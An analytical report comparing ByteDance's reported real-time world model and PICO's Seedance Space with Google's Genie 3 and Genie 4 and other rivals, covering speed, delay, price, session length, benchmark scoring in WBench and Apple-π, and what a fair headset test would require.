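### Whether anyone linked it to Bloomberg's report

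爱范儿 made the most direct link, identifying Seedance Space as the "world model" in leaks from earlier in the year. It doesn't say which leaks, and either Bloomberg's story or the June report about Seed's goals would fit. It also cites no source inside ByteDance for this. The writer may have matched a rumoured model for Pico with the one shown on stage.

字母榜's *15999的新PICO，装得下字节的新“世界”吗？*, published the day after the launch, is more cautious. It repeats the reported frame rate and delay, then lists Seedance Space with Depth Anything 3, Seed3D 2.0 and the reconstructed scenes as parts of ByteDance's work on space. It calls PICO the most direct hardware for trying out Zhang Yiming's plans for world models. It describes Seedance Space as a step toward an interactive model and does not equate the two. In September, Road to VR had likewise mentioned Bloomberg's story and the headset's postponement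 together without claiming that one explained the other.

差评, 凤凰网科技 and ITBear all describe Seedance Space without mentioning Bloomberg's report. No known launch coverage quotes anyone from ByteDance or PICO on the connection between the two, so the published claims of a connection are all journalists' interpretations.

爱范儿's use of "world model" also fits a complaint people in the industry had already made. Wu Wei, founder of the Chinese company Manifold Space (流形空间), warned earlier in 2026 that the term's definition was expanding without limit, much as that of "metaverse" had, 李 reports. Companies had a financial incentive to use the label, since Chinese companies associated with the idea raised 66.6 billion yuan in the first seven months of the year, according to a report 李 cites.

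### Early sales and the doubts about demand

ITBear reported on 4 December that the first batch of 1,000 headsets had sold out on launch day. The article gives its source only as "the internet", so this is weak evidence. Even if the report is true, the sell-out mostly reflects PICO's decision to offer 1,000 a day at the introductory price.

The market researcher IDC put worldwide shipments of virtual- and mixed-reality headsets at 548,000 in the second quarter of 2026, or about 6,000 a day, according to 字母榜's launch article. By comparison, a thousand a day would be a good start for one expensive model in one country. But buyers in the first five days got 2,500 yuan off and a package of accessories, so as of 6 December there was no record of how the headset sells at full price.

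PICO's head, Li Xiaokai, gave journalists no sales forecast and said the team also cared about whether buyers would keep using the headset. Four days isn't long enough to judge that either, because new owners tend to try everything in the first week. The number who still open PICO Story in March would be more useful.

字母榜 published the most sceptical of the launch articles. It called the product solid but asked why an ordinary person needs a headset at all. IDC's figure was down 23.3% on a year earlier, Apple had reportedly paused a major redesign of Vision Pro, and Meta had lowered the priority of virtual reality. Competitors were moving to light AI glasses that cost a tenth as much or less. The article also argued that people may have no main reason to buy a device meant for office work, films, games and creation at once. 差评's writer was far more enthusiastic but said they might not order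 one because of the price.

Li replied that glasses can't yet provide immersive stories or a deep understanding of the surrounding space. Li also said PICO had about 13,000 business customers and that its robot-related work had grown about tenfold since 2025. Business demand could keep the headset business going through weak consumer sales, though a robotics company has no obvious use for PICO Story.

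### Whether ByteDance's strengths carry over to interactive worlds

Two days after Bloomberg's story, 李 asked Guo Tao, an angel investor and AI specialist, whether ByteDance could build the interactive model. Guo replied that the company had grown through short videos and recommendation algorithms, which were designed for flat feeds and were a whole generation of technology away from real-time 3D interaction. He said it lacked data on physical interaction from robots and virtual reality, and was relatively weak in physics simulation and the underlying 3D algorithms.

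The shortage of interaction data is a serious problem. When a Douyin user swipes past a clip, ByteDance learns that the user didn't want to see it. But a world model has to learn how the view changes when somebody turns left, or what happens to a cup when somebody pushes it, and an ordinary phone video doesn't include a record of those actions.

A partial way around this is to infer actions from videos that have no action labels, as Google's first Genie learned to do with internet videos in 2024, 字母榜 recounted in October. If that approach works at a larger scale, ByteDance's enormous supply of footage becomes valuable again. Guo counts that footage among the company's advantages, along with data on user behaviour and long experience running large systems. PICO might also help, since it works with more than 160 robotics companies and showed collecting robot training data as one use of the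 headset. It is not known whether those companies let ByteDance train on the data they collect.

Guo also understated what Seed had published by September. That work included models that recover 3D structure and a 2025 video model whose view followed camera movements in real time. Seedance Space adds some evidence that ByteDance can handle depth, but no evidence about interaction.

Tan Dai of Volcano Engine favours video generation as a route to world models. Tan argues that it requires few assumptions about the data and little special collection, because a model can learn without labels from the huge amount of existing video. Tan said a robotics company was already using Seedance to make synthetic training data for its own model.

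Tan's company sells access to Seedance, so this is partly a sales argument, and a customer's decision to use synthetic data doesn't show that its physics is right. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University concluded in July that video models mostly match surface patterns and have no stable model of physical states, according to 李. A robot trained on incorrect friction may drop real cups, but somebody playing through a short drama would probably accept a cup that falls a little too slowly, provided it is still on the floor when they look back. Tan's case is therefore stronger for the entertainment model Bloomberg described than for robots, although a clip generator would still need to be made fast and responsive.

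In October, the day after Google released Genie 4, 字母榜 published a commentary that put less weight on the technology. It argued that Zhang Yiming's talent is for turning techniques into habits. ByteDance reduced choosing the next video to a swipe, although Zhang did not invent recommendation algorithms, and a world model will need something equally simple. 字母榜 expects creators to matter a great deal, because an endless world without goals or conflict is only a space. ByteDance has creators who could design the characters, rules and starting situations, and it has Douyin to distribute the results.

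This is a good argument about how ByteDance could use a finished model, but it doesn't help ByteDance finish one. The comparison with the swipe also fails on cost, because a live world needs new computation for every user. 字母榜 itself notes that an unstable network would spoil the experience.

In October 字母榜 named lightness and low price as PICO's advantages, but the headset PICO launched five weeks later, though light, cost 15,999 yuan. ByteDance has also failed once before to repeat its phone success on headsets. According to 字母榜's launch article, the company's spending on virtual-reality content did not produce a lasting supply. ByteDance might avoid the problem by offering interactive worlds on phones and computers first, since Tim's demonstration needed only a keyboard and mouse.

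ByteDance also has a more profitable use for its video researchers. 凤凰网科技 reports that Seedance earned half its revenue abroad by early November, after almost fivefold growth there in six months. 字母榜's launch article describes world models as a distant exploration compared with that business. That description fits poorly with the reports that Zhang was personally directing computing power to a world model.

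Guo thought ByteDance would risk being displaced by the next way of using computers if it gave up on world models, but that the technical approaches had not yet converged and there was no certain immediate gain. Guo expected large-scale use to take three to five years, because data, simulation tools and devices would have to mature along with the models. That forecast is about mass adoption, so it is compatible with ByteDance releasing a limited preview much sooner.

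## Rival real-time world models: speed, duration and access

ByteDance had not released its world model by the beginning of December 2026, but developers could already pay to use a rival, Genie 4, which Google opened to them on 19 November. Bloomberg's source said ByteDance's model runs at 20 fps and responds to a key press in 0.05 seconds. Genie 4 runs slightly faster, at 24 fps, but takes four to ten times as long to respond.

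### Genie 3 and Project Genie

When Parker-Holder and Fruchter announced Genie 3 in August 2025, it could turn a text prompt into a 720p world that users explored at 24 fps. Users could also type changes during play, which the two called "promptable world events" in a conference keynote. According to 字母榜, users could change the weather or add people and objects. At first, Google let only selected testers use the model.

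In January 2026, Google released a reduced version of Genie 3 as a web app for US subscribers to AI Ultra, its top AI plan (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). Each world lasted about 60 seconds. TechSpot noted that the controls lagged and that users could not yet edit a running world, a feature Google had already demonstrated. Google offered subscribers mid-session prompts with Genie 4 in November, according to the announcement quoted in らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026). That was 15 months after the first demonstration, so Tim's request for a spoon on stage in October is weak evidence that ByteDance's users will soon be able to add objects to a running world.

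The Genie 3 research model could stay consistent for a few minutes, according to Google's announcement and keynote. Some accounts give one minute because Project Genie, the public version, ended each world after 60 seconds.

This also explains a misleading comparison in the coverage of Genie 4. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported that Genie 4 stays consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) makes the same comparison, citing The Verge, but specifies the trial version of Genie 3. Two minutes is double the limit of that public version, but no improvement on what Google had claimed for the research model.

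Google extended Genie 3 sessions in Project Genie to three minutes on 18 November, 凤凰网科技 reports, so the older model now has longer sessions than the newer one. Google may have set the original 60-second limit to save computing power, or it may have improved the model since January.

### What a user can do in Genie 4

A Genie 4 world starts from a text description, a picture or both. The user moves with a keyboard and mouse and types further instructions to move the camera, change the weather or add a character. One example on Google DeepMind's product page starts from an illustration of a city street and a prompt for a camera that can turn into the side streets.

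虎嗅网 describes a test video that a user posted on X. A rat in a suit sits at a Victorian tea table, and the user types that a porcupine walks past, the rat grows wings and the rat flies. The rat takes off and lands on a coffee cup while a row of porcupines walks by behind it. If that description is exact, the user asked for one porcupine and got several. The scene still stayed coherent through three odd requests, which is a harder test than a walk through an empty street.

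Several of Google's example prompts seem written to prevent specific errors. One for a river scene specifies exactly two axolotls and ends with "Do not mix animal species or add legs!" The prompt for the illustrated street excludes readable text from all signs and buildings. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Genie 4 often produces legible text only when it is in the initial description.

Bloomberg's account of the ByteDance model included voice control, but Google does not describe spoken commands for Genie 4. In Google's recordings, people steer the scene by typing, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the developer version can't accept live audio or video. A developer could add speech recognition and send Genie 4 the transcript, but transcription would add to the roughly one to two seconds a typed change already takes to appear.

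Google's recordings are somewhat better evidence than the October demonstration. Google says they all show real-time interaction with a standard keyboard and mouse, while ByteDance has published no such statement about Tim's session. But Google also says it shortened the sequences, so viewers can't use them to measure the wait after a typed request or to tell how many attempts Google discarded.

### How Gemini directs the scene

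A model that predicts video frame by frame can produce a convincing fire without showing sensible consequences. To address this, Genie 4 is paired with Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's general-purpose models, which monitors the scene and plans what should happen next. The research team calls the combination a hybrid world model, according to 虎嗅网.

虎嗅网 gives the example of a kitchen stove catching fire. Smoke should appear, the sprinklers should start and the people should react. Gemini breaks the event into steps and checks the images Genie 4 generates to see whether each step has happened. If the user intervenes, for example by typing that the cook has put out the fire, Gemini revises the remaining steps. It also guides the scene between the user's instructions, so events can continue while the user only watches.

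In the robotics experiment on the product page, a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a detailed plan for a robot's task. Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the scene, so a user doesn't have to type the instructions.

This division probably also helps with speed. At 24 fps, Genie 4 has to deliver a frame about every 42 milliseconds, far too little time for a language model to reason about fire safety. Gemini can take longer to reason while Genie 4 keeps producing frames, but it has no direct control over the picture. It can call for the sprinklers to start, but Genie 4 still has to draw the water falling from the right place and keep the floor wet in later frames.

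A third model, Gemini Omni, provides the basis for how things look and behave. Google says the result can simulate collisions and aerodynamics, and 虎嗅网 mentions scenes of spinning maple seeds, silk moving in the wind and people walking through a crowded station. These scenes look natural, but Google selected them, and a falling seed can look convincing even if its speed is wrong.

虎嗅网 reports that some early testers have used Genie 4 to try out camera angles, lighting and dialogue before filming. Tim demonstrated nearly the same use with the scene from *King of Comedy*, so Genie 4 already competes directly with ByteDance's model for this use.

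### Sound and stated weaknesses

Genie 4 generates stereo sound with the picture, including background noise, effects, music and characters' speech, whereas Genie 3 was silent. According to 虎嗅网, DeepMind research engineer Hang Qi told an interviewer that one model predicts sound and picture together, with some help from Gemini when the sound depends on understanding the situation. This approach should make it easier to match the sound of a footstep to the moment the foot lands than adding sound later with a second system.

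Genie 4 was Google's first real-time world model with sound. A few months earlier, Runway, a US company known for its video models, had released GWM Worlds 2, which is also interactive and has sound.

Google DeepMind says that details and objects in its model can drift, and that this becomes more noticeable as a session runs longer, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around. The model also has trouble with complex interactions between users and several independent characters, can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, and sometimes gets sound wrong. Diego Rivas, a product manager at DeepMind, acknowledged that the team had not fully worked out how to ensure that sound and text are accurate.

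The product page gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction, half the figure in the press coverage. The developer documentation, as reported by 凤凰网科技, largely explains the difference. Google allows sessions of up to 120 seconds, but the picture is most coherent and objects persist best in the first 45 to 90. One minute is therefore a better guide than two to how long the world stays coherent.

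Genie 4 generates frames from a rolling window of recent material and doesn't build a lasting 3D scene. Users can't reopen a world after the session ends. If they start again from the same picture and prompt, the new street might have a different shop around the corner. A game or a serial drama would need a way around this limit.

### Delay and price

On a fast network, Genie 4 takes about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to a key press, according to a Google developer guide cited by the technology site Unite.AI and reported by 凤凰网科技. The guide also warns of obvious stuttering if data takes more than 150 milliseconds to travel to Google's servers and back. Google serves the model only from US data centres, which is a disadvantage for users far away.

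Genie 4 produces an image every 0.04 seconds, but users wait at least five times as long to see the effect of a key press. This makes it more likely that ByteDance's figure of 0.05 seconds is the gap between images at 20 fps, rather than the full delay between a movement and its effect. If it is the full delay, ByteDance had a system in September that responded at least four times faster than the one Google put on sale in November. That is possible, but it would need much better evidence than one insider's account.

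Google charges $17.50 per million tokens of video with sound, and each frame counts as 240 tokens. The price per minute is therefore

$$240 \times 24 \times 60 \times \frac{\$17.50}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$6.05$$

A full two-minute session costs about $12, and an hour of play, which would take 30 sessions, costs about $363. Closing the browser tab doesn't stop the charges, because the server keeps generating the world until the developer's software explicitly signals to Google that the session is over.

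These prices would be a serious problem for the short dramas that Bloomberg's sources mentioned. At Google's rate, 20 minutes of live video costs $121 per viewer, so a thousand viewers exploring separate worlds would cost $121,000. ByteDance would pay its own computing costs, which may be much lower than Google's retail price. Still, it could generate a Seedance Space film once and show it to all thousand viewers.

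Google's usage limits also suggest that it expects developers to build prototypes for now. There is no free tier, and the three paid tiers allow two, five and ten simultaneous sessions, so even on the highest tier a class of thirty students could not each explore a world at once. Google recommends the model for testing interactive ideas, visualising spaces, and training robots and software agents.

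Access has still widened quickly. Google announced Genie 4 for trusted testers on 28 October. On 18 November, it opened the model to eligible AI Ultra subscribers and let subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan join a waiting list (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It released the model to developers a day later (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*). The first public version of Genie 3 came almost six months after it was announced.

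### Open models and other competitors

Robbyant, a robotics company in the Ant Group, has released the weights of LingBot-World 2.0, so developers can run the model on their own machines. Robbyant says it has 14 billion parameters and generates 720p video at 60 fps. That frame rate is two and a half times Genie 4's and three times what Yuan and colleagues reported for a model of the same size on one H100 chip.

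A model of that size is too large for most home computers, but a company could run it on its own servers without accepting Google's session limits or sending its users' movements to the US. The model could be a more practical starting point than Genie 4 for a rival headset maker that has no research team like Seed.

A rate of 60 fps would meet Google's recommendation for headset apps that track only rotation, but not the 75 fps it recommends for apps that also track position. If the second eye's picture took as long to generate as the first, the rate would fall to 30 fps. Even at 60 fps, the delay could be long if the model generates many frames at a time.

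Two long-running models from Tencent differ in how much of a session they keep in memory. *WorldPlay*, from the Hunyuan team, responds to a keyboard and mouse and keeps useful views from much earlier in the session, so a place can look the same when the user returns. The *Genshin Impact* model by Hu and colleagues ran for an hour but keeps only the last 16 seconds in memory. Players who want to revisit places would probably prefer a shorter session with better memory to an hour of clean pictures.

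Alibaba's HappyOyster 1.0, HiDream-O1-World and Duo v1 (released in November 2026) also compete in this field. ByteDance therefore has Chinese rivals as well as Google.

### Worlds that software stores

World Labs' Atlas and language models that operate 3D software take a different approach from Genie's frame-by-frame generation. A language model connected to a 3D program writes commands to build a room and add a door. The program stores the result, and an ordinary graphics engine draws it from wherever the user stands. The user can save the room, reopen it later and correct a single measurement. The engine can also draw a view for each eye with exactly matching geometry. However, nothing happens unless the model or a programmer has provided for it. If a user pushes a cup off a table, the program needs a physics engine to make it fall and a prepared way for it to break, whereas Genie can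 generate the fall and the break without either, though perhaps incorrectly.

PICO CLI, the coding tool PICO launched in December, uses this approach. Investors and manufacturers are interested in several approaches. AMD announced in September that it would buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion, and Amazon was reportedly negotiating in October to pay about $7 billion for Decart, another AI startup, according to 虎嗅网.

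### Google's and ByteDance's models side by side

| Model | User's control | Picture and speed | Duration | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3, as announced | Movement and typed changes | 720p, 24 fps | A few minutes | Selected testers |
| Genie 3 in Project Genie | Movement; no typed changes at launch | 720p, about 24 fps | 60 seconds at launch, three minutes since November 2026 | AI Ultra subscribers |
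| Genie 4 | Keyboard, mouse and typed changes | 720p, 24 fps; responds to keys in 0.2 to 0.5 seconds | Up to 120 seconds for developers, best in the first 45 to 90 | AI Ultra subscribers and paying developers |
| The reported ByteDance model | Voice or movement | 20 fps and about 0.05 seconds, from one insider; resolution not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not released |
| The October demonstration | Typed requests, keyboard, mouse and drawing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not released |
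| Seedance Space | A prompt before generation; the viewer then only looks around | "16K-class" at the centre; frame rate not disclosed | Not disclosed | PICO Space Pro owners in China |

The ByteDance model with the most impressive speed figures has the weakest evidence behind it, and the ByteDance model that people can buy isn't interactive. Google's Genie 4 has less impressive figures, but developers can check them for about $6 a minute.

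Wu Yonghui's internal goal was for Seed to match itself against Genie 3. That has become harder because Google has improved Genie 3 and released a successor. If ByteDance now releases a world model with one-minute sessions and no sound, it will resemble Project Genie as it was in January.

### Which of them work in a headset

Google does not present Genie 4 as a headset model, and the developer version produces only a flat 16:9 picture, without a separate image for each eye. A developer could show this picture on a virtual screen inside a headset, but the wearer would see the world as if through a window. The November update also lets Genie 3 generate 360-degree panoramas, which can surround a viewer but don't by themselves give depth or respond when the viewer steps forward.

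If a developer connected the wearer's head movements to Genie 4's camera and stretched the picture across the whole view, a delay of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds would put the picture 20 to 50 degrees out of place when the head turned at 100 degrees per second. The headset could shift the last image to compensate, but Genie 4 generates nothing beyond the frame, so the wearer would see an empty strip at the side. For use in a headset, Genie 4 would need a wider picture or a much faster response, and preferably both.

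Researchers have come closer than product developers to an interactive world model in a headset. Xie and colleagues' Quest 3 system followed the wearer's head and hands, but slowly. Zhang and colleagues showed a generated character in stereo, but not a world the wearer could walk through. An interactive model that worked well in a PICO headset would therefore give ByteDance something Google does not yet sell, even if it looked worse than Genie 4 on a monitor.

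### Why the figures do not produce a ranking

A frame rate doesn't show how much video a model generates unless the resolution is also known. At 720p and 24 fps, Genie 4 generates about 22 million pixels a second. Lin and colleagues' ByteDance model has a slightly higher frame rate on one chip, 24.8 fps, but its frames have only a third as many pixels, so it generates fewer than eight million a second. A 20 fps stream that filled both of the headset views described earlier, which total 32 million pixels, would need 640 million a second. If the reported ByteDance model really ran at 20 fps, it could generate far fewer pixels a second than Genie 4 or almost 30 times as many, depending on its resolution.

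The number of chips matters just as much. Lin and colleagues used one chip for their small picture and eight for 720p, which has three times as many pixels. A company can therefore improve its published figures by using more hardware, without improving the model. Google's price per minute gives some idea of what a user must pay, but it could include a large profit or a subsidy.

Session length depends on what the user does and when the developer chooses to end the session. Google DeepMind says that edits and movement both make drift more noticeable, so a minute of watching a boat on a pond is much easier to sustain than a minute of crossing a city and adding six characters. Google can stop Genie 4 after 120 seconds while the picture is still good, and a research team can let its model run for an hour after it no longer retains the starting point.

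Models with the same speed may also differ greatly in the control they give users. It is easier to keep a world stable if the user can only walk through it than if they can also change what is in it, for example by giving a rat wings. Hang Qi describes a similar trade-off in Genie 4, whose team repeatedly adjusted the model's configuration to balance picture quality, speed and computing power. A fair comparison would give each model the same starting picture, route and edits, and measure the delay at the user's screen.

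## Benchmark tests of interactive world models

*WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) already gives every model the same starting picture and route, but it does not measure the delay. It has 289 test cases, each with a picture, a description of the world and a series of instructions, or turns, with 1,058 turns in all. The team comes from Fudan University and LongCat, the AI group of the Chinese delivery company Meituan.

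More than half of the turns are movements. In the others, the user asks a character to do something, changes the surroundings (rain begins, a gate opens) or switches between first-person and third-person views. The team scores the resulting videos with 22 metrics in five groups: picture quality, fit with the description, response to instructions, consistency and physics.

### From a prompt to a score

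One test case starts with a man on a dirt path between rows of vines in Tuscany. The key sequence is W, D, S, A, so he should walk forward, right, back and left, and end up roughly where he started. Genie 3 was only available as a web page, so Ying and colleagues had an AI agent operate it. The agent uploaded the picture and text, waited for the world to load, held each key for five seconds and downloaded the video.

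A program called MegaSaM then estimates the camera's position and direction in every frame, and the team compares this path with an ideal one built from the key presses:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} + \text{consistency}}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{e_{\text{position}} + e_{\text{rotation}}}{2}$$

One error is the distance from the ideal path as a fraction of the path's length, and the other is the equivalent for the camera's direction. Neither can exceed 1. Consistency uses the same formula to compare turns that should mirror each other, in this case forward with back and right with left. The team then multiplies the result by 100.

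In the vineyard, Alibaba's HappyOyster got 98.5 for accuracy and 91.2 for consistency, for an overall score of 94.8, according to Meituan LongCat's project page. Genie 3 got 57.5 for accuracy and 6.9 for consistency, for an overall score of 32.2. Its opposite movements evidently looked nothing like mirror images. The vineyard was an unusually bad case for Genie 3, which averaged 73.3 on navigation.

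The test scales the ideal path to match the distance the model covered, so slow and fast movement can both get full marks. It compares the two paths at 20 points spaced evenly along each, regardless of timing. If a model paused for half a second after every key press, its path would keep the same shape and its score would hardly change. A lag lowers the score only if the previous movement continues into the next turn.

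### Which scores come from automatic judges

All 22 metrics are automatic. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, produce seven of them. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-lite produces six, which cover how well the output matches the description, the three kinds of instruction other than movement, and cause and effect. The seventh covers visible faults, such as objects passing through each other, and comes from a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL that the team trained on experts' ratings. More specialised programs compute the other 15.

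For example, when the instruction is for a wizard to pick up a crystal staff, the Doubao model answers five yes-or-no questions about frames from that turn: whether the scene stayed unchanged, whether the event happened, whether it finished, whether the details were right and whether anything unrelated appeared. Each answer that matches the expected one earns 20 points.

ByteDance's model therefore helps to grade ByteDance's Seedance 1.5, one of the 20 models. The scores show no obvious favouritism, since Alibaba's Wan 2.7 beat Seedance on all six of the Doubao metrics. The team also had 400 people compare pairs of videos without knowing which models had made them. The resulting rankings almost matched the automatic ones on all ten aspects tested. But each ranking contained only four to six models, so the agreement is better evidence for large differences between models than for gaps of one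 or two points.

Consistency needs a special precaution because a video that hardly moves always looks consistent. For routes that turn away and come back, the team calculates

$$s = s_{\text{return}} \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{1 - s_{\min}}{0.15}\right)$$

Here $s_{\text{return}}$ is the similarity between the first frame and the frame where the camera faces that way again, and $s_{\min}$ is the lowest similarity between the first frame and any of ten frames sampled along the way. If the user really turns away from the red door, $s_{\min}$ is low and the second factor is 1. If the picture never changes, $s_{\min}$ is 1 and the score is zero. This correction cut the InSpatio-World model's score from 93.8 to 66.5.

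### The leaderboard

The benchmark tested all 20 models on the 158 cases that involve navigation. The table shows some of the results from late May 2026, plus an August entry, HiDream-O1-World.

| Model | Type | Average | Navigation | Physics | Consistency | Fit with description | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1-World (August) | Interactive | 80.9 | Not given | 73.3 | 88.0 | Not given | Not given |
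| Kling 3.0 | Clip generator | 79.2 | 70.3 | 69.3 | 82.5 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| LingBot-World | Interactive | 78.8 | 79.8 | 71.2 | 88.9 | 72.6 | 81.5 |
| Wan 2.7 | Clip generator | 78.5 | 66.0 | 71.8 | 80.5 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| HY-World 1.5 | Interactive | 78.4 | 87.5 | 66.3 | 86.0 | 72.2 | 80.2 |
| HappyOyster | Interactive | 77.1 | 85.1 | 63.5 | 83.3 | 74.2 | 79.3 |
| Seedance 1.5 | Clip generator | 76.5 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
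| Genie 3 | Interactive | 74.1 | 73.3 | 65.7 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 77.4 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | Interactive | 71.2 | 83.5 | 59.3 | 72.9 | 63.6 | 76.9 |

Kling 3.0 led a test of interactive world models in May, although it is a clip generator. Ying and colleagues included clip generators by having them make a new clip for each turn, starting from the last frame of the previous one. The scores don't account for waiting time, either for clip generators or for LingBot-World, the predecessor of the 60 fps version. LingBot-World needed about 269 seconds on one A100 chip for each second of video, so a five-second turn would take about 22 minutes. Matrix-Game 3.0, which generated video twice as fast as it plays, came 16th.

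The Chinese company HiDream.ai announced its scores in a press release, *HiDream.ai Advances Its Native Omni-Modal Roadmap* (2026), which describes 80.9 as the average score on the navigation board. This must be the average of all five groups rather than the score for navigation itself, because HY-World 1.5 already had 87.5 for navigation in May. The average is 1.7 points above Kling's. HiDream.ai's 73.3 for physics was also higher than any physics score on the May board, but its 88.0 for consistency was below LingBot-World's 88.9.

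The press release also mentions gains of 13.6% and 12.7% over "the industry average" on the two physics metrics. If this means the average of the 20 models from May, the scores would be about 66.8 for visible faults and 79.7 for cause and effect, with a physics score of 73.2. The company's figures are therefore consistent with each other. They suggest that its lead came from having fewer visible faults, since Wan 2.7 scored higher on cause and effect, at 83.3.

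It is unclear whether another model has passed HiDream's since August. Genie 3's 12th place in May is a poor guide to Google's current standing because Google has since released Genie 4.

### Physics: Apple-π

WBench's physics scores depend on a model's rating of whether a video looks right. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, also compares videos with motion calculated from the laws of mechanics. Its 400 cases show simple solids that fall, slide, collide or stay at rest. In free fall, for example, $h = \frac{1}{2}gt^2$, so a ball that drops 75 centimetres should land after 0.39 seconds, or about eight frames at 20 fps.

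The model receives a first frame with the relevant quantities printed beside the objects. It then has five tasks: reproduce the numbers, isolate the objects, choose the right formula from four and fill it in, show where everything will be at a given moment, and generate the whole motion. The final score is the average of the five task scores and ranges from 0 to 1. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judges criteria such as whether the formula is correct and legible, while programs measure positions and speeds.

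The researchers tested 11 models in July. Five were video models: Seedance 2.0, Google's Veo 3.1, Wan2.2, a version of Wan2.2 with extra training in visual reasoning, and Tencent's HunyuanVideo-1.5. The other six combine image understanding with image generation and include OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2.

GPT Image 2 scored highest overall, at 0.704. Among the video models, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 scored highest, at 0.473, while Veo 3.1 scored 0.313. In a September article about ByteDance, 李 cited Seedance's score as a sign of how immature the technology was, but didn't mention whose model it was.

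These averages measure physics less well than they seem to, because several tasks reward legible text. The retrained Wan2.2 got 0.923 for reproducing the numbers and 0.001 for the formula. The last task is the most relevant to a world model, since someone who pushes a ball off a table wants to see it fall properly, not read the equation. Seedance 2.0 got 0.315 on it, about twice Veo's 0.160. GPT Image 2 got 0.406, but it had to draw only a few separate frames, not a continuous video.

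The 11 models do not include Seedance 2.5 or Genie 4. The best video score from July is 0.473, and it is unclear whether a newer model has beaten it.

### What the scores say about ByteDance

Seedance 1.5 is the only ByteDance model among the 20 on WBench, and Seedance 2.0 is the only one on *Apple-π*. Both are clip generators, so neither benchmark includes an interactive ByteDance model, such as the one Tim demonstrated or the one Lin and colleagues published in 2025. The only known comparison of ByteDance's world model with its rivals still comes from the anonymous account of an internal test.

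The Seedance scores offer some indirect evidence about ByteDance's real-time model. Seedance 2.0 led the video models on *Apple-π* by a clear margin, although Guo Tao had called ByteDance relatively weak in physics simulation. Seedance 1.5 also had the best picture quality on WBench in May. It scored 80.4 when asked to change something in the scene, close to Wan 2.7's leading 84.0, which is encouraging for requests like Tim's about the spoon.

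Seedance 1.5 was weaker on control, scoring 68.0 for navigation, almost 20 points behind HY-World 1.5. Across the 20 models, Ying and colleagues found practically no correlation between navigation and picture quality ($r = -0.12$) or physics ($r = -0.15$). Good videos from Seedance are therefore weak evidence that ByteDance can build a world model that users can steer accurately.

### What is missing for a headset

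Ying and colleagues list some models' generation speeds but don't score them, and leave real-time testing for later. *iWorld-Bench* (2026), which covers 14 interactive models, also leaves real-time performance and long-term consistency to future work. Developers at a July panel of six Chinese companies, reported by 虎嗅网, complained about tests that reward pretty pictures, and two of them counted speed among the core measures.

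WBench tolerates different walking speeds, which is sensible on a monitor but wrong for a headset. If a wearer leans 10 centimetres to the left, the viewpoint has to move the same distance, and a model that moves it 20 centimetres will make the room seem to slide. The test also uses separate key presses, whereas a head moves continuously.

The sessions are short, with an average of 3.7 turns per case and a maximum of nine, or 45 seconds at five seconds a turn. Even so, navigation scores fall by 33 points between the first turn and the fourth or later ones. In July, 机器之心 reported on a separate benchmark for changes that happen out of view, such as the water level rising in a bottle while the person filling it looks out of the window.

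Neither WBench nor *Apple-π* checks whether the images for the two eyes agree. The nearest equivalent is a robotics test described in *TriWorldBench* (钟, 2026), which checks whether generated views from a robot's head and two wrists show the same action at the same stage. Those views can look very different and still pass. The two images in a headset have to match almost point for point, so a check of whether both show a hand holding a cup would miss most of the errors that strain a viewer's eyes. Measuring comfort also requires someone to wear the headset, so a video file isn't enough.

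### A fair test against Genie 4

Genie 4 produces a flat picture, so the first comparison should be on a monitor. Both models would start from the same images and descriptions, at the same resolution. Someone independent of both companies would choose the routes and requests after each company had fixed the version it was submitting, so that neither could tune its model to the test.

To measure the delay, a tester could film the keyboard and screen together at 240 frames a second. A delay of 0.05 seconds would last 12 frames, and Genie 4's fastest response, 0.2 seconds, would last 48, so a small counting error would not hide the difference. The tester should use each model from a location near its servers and report the network delay separately, because Google's servers are all in the United States.

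To test consistency, the user would turn away from the red door for five, 20 and 45 seconds before looking back. Some sessions would add an object while the door was out of view, and others would set something in motion before the user turned away. The tester would have to publish every session, including the failures. If a model kept the door red in 40 of 50 sessions, its true success rate would probably be between about 70% and 90%. Fifty one-minute sessions with Genie 4 would cost roughly $300.

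WBench uses a ByteDance model as its judge and *Apple-π* uses a Google one, so either would be used to score its own maker's product. Human judges who don't know which model made each video would be better, perhaps with an automatic judge from a third company to handle the volume.

A second test would compare ByteDance's model in the headset with an ordinary computer-generated scene instead of Genie 4. Volunteers would spend 20 minutes in each on different days, in random order, and rate their nausea before and after each session. Software could check the two eyes' images by matching points between them. If the two viewpoints are level and face the same way, each point should appear at the same height in both images, and any vertical gap is an error. This check also works on finished films, so testers could try it on Seedance Space now if PICO lets them export the files.
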